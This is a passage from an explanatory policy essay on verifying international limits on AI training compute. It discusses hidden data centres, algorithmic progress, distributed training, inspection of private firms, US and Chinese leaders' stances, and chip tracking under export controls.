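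Even without an agreement, a government can keep large AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections would expose less. Harack and colleagues recommend this, and also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before the armed forces moved them to secret locations.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to valuable markets. This might work for a targeting system inside a weapon, but it would be much harder for a general model used by both intelligence officers and accountants. The Pentagon's contracts with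 AI developers are largely for general models.

### Better algorithms, scattered chips and unwilling governments

Algorithmic progress is the most serious technical objection. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and 10,000 chips could then produce it in 90 days. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and eventually a site too small for satellites to find could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites. An agreement could still delay the most advanced models or give governments time to prepare, but it probably couldn't keep an old capability out of reach indefinitely.

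Developers may also learn to train one model across many distant sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical and conclude that inspectors would need to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. Limits on connection speed would help at known sites, but not at hidden ones. Inspecting each additional site also exposes more secrets, so spreading out training makes both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements harder to meet.

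Private ownership has more mixed effects. A company may refuse to let a foreign inspector near a model that cost billions of dollars, and an American president would need legal authority to force it to. According to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments already monitor many private commercial sites continuously, though admitting a rival's officials would be a much bigger step. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose fewer security risks at civilian sites than at military ones, if the civilian sites do no secret government work. Some companies might even gain from verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how a buyer used its chips, they might replace some export bans with permission to sell.

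In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His objection doesn't rule out a bilateral agreement, and Xi's general support for coordination doesn't show that he would admit American inspectors. Positions can also change. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

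The United States has reasons to develop some of these tools even if it never wants a treaty. Its export controls depend on knowing where chips go after a sale and what buyers do with them, and Ansari observes that the controls provide no way to find out. Delay could also make chips harder to track. Ansari cites an estimate that if development of new metering for chips began in early 2027, chips with it would not be in wide enough use until sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries.
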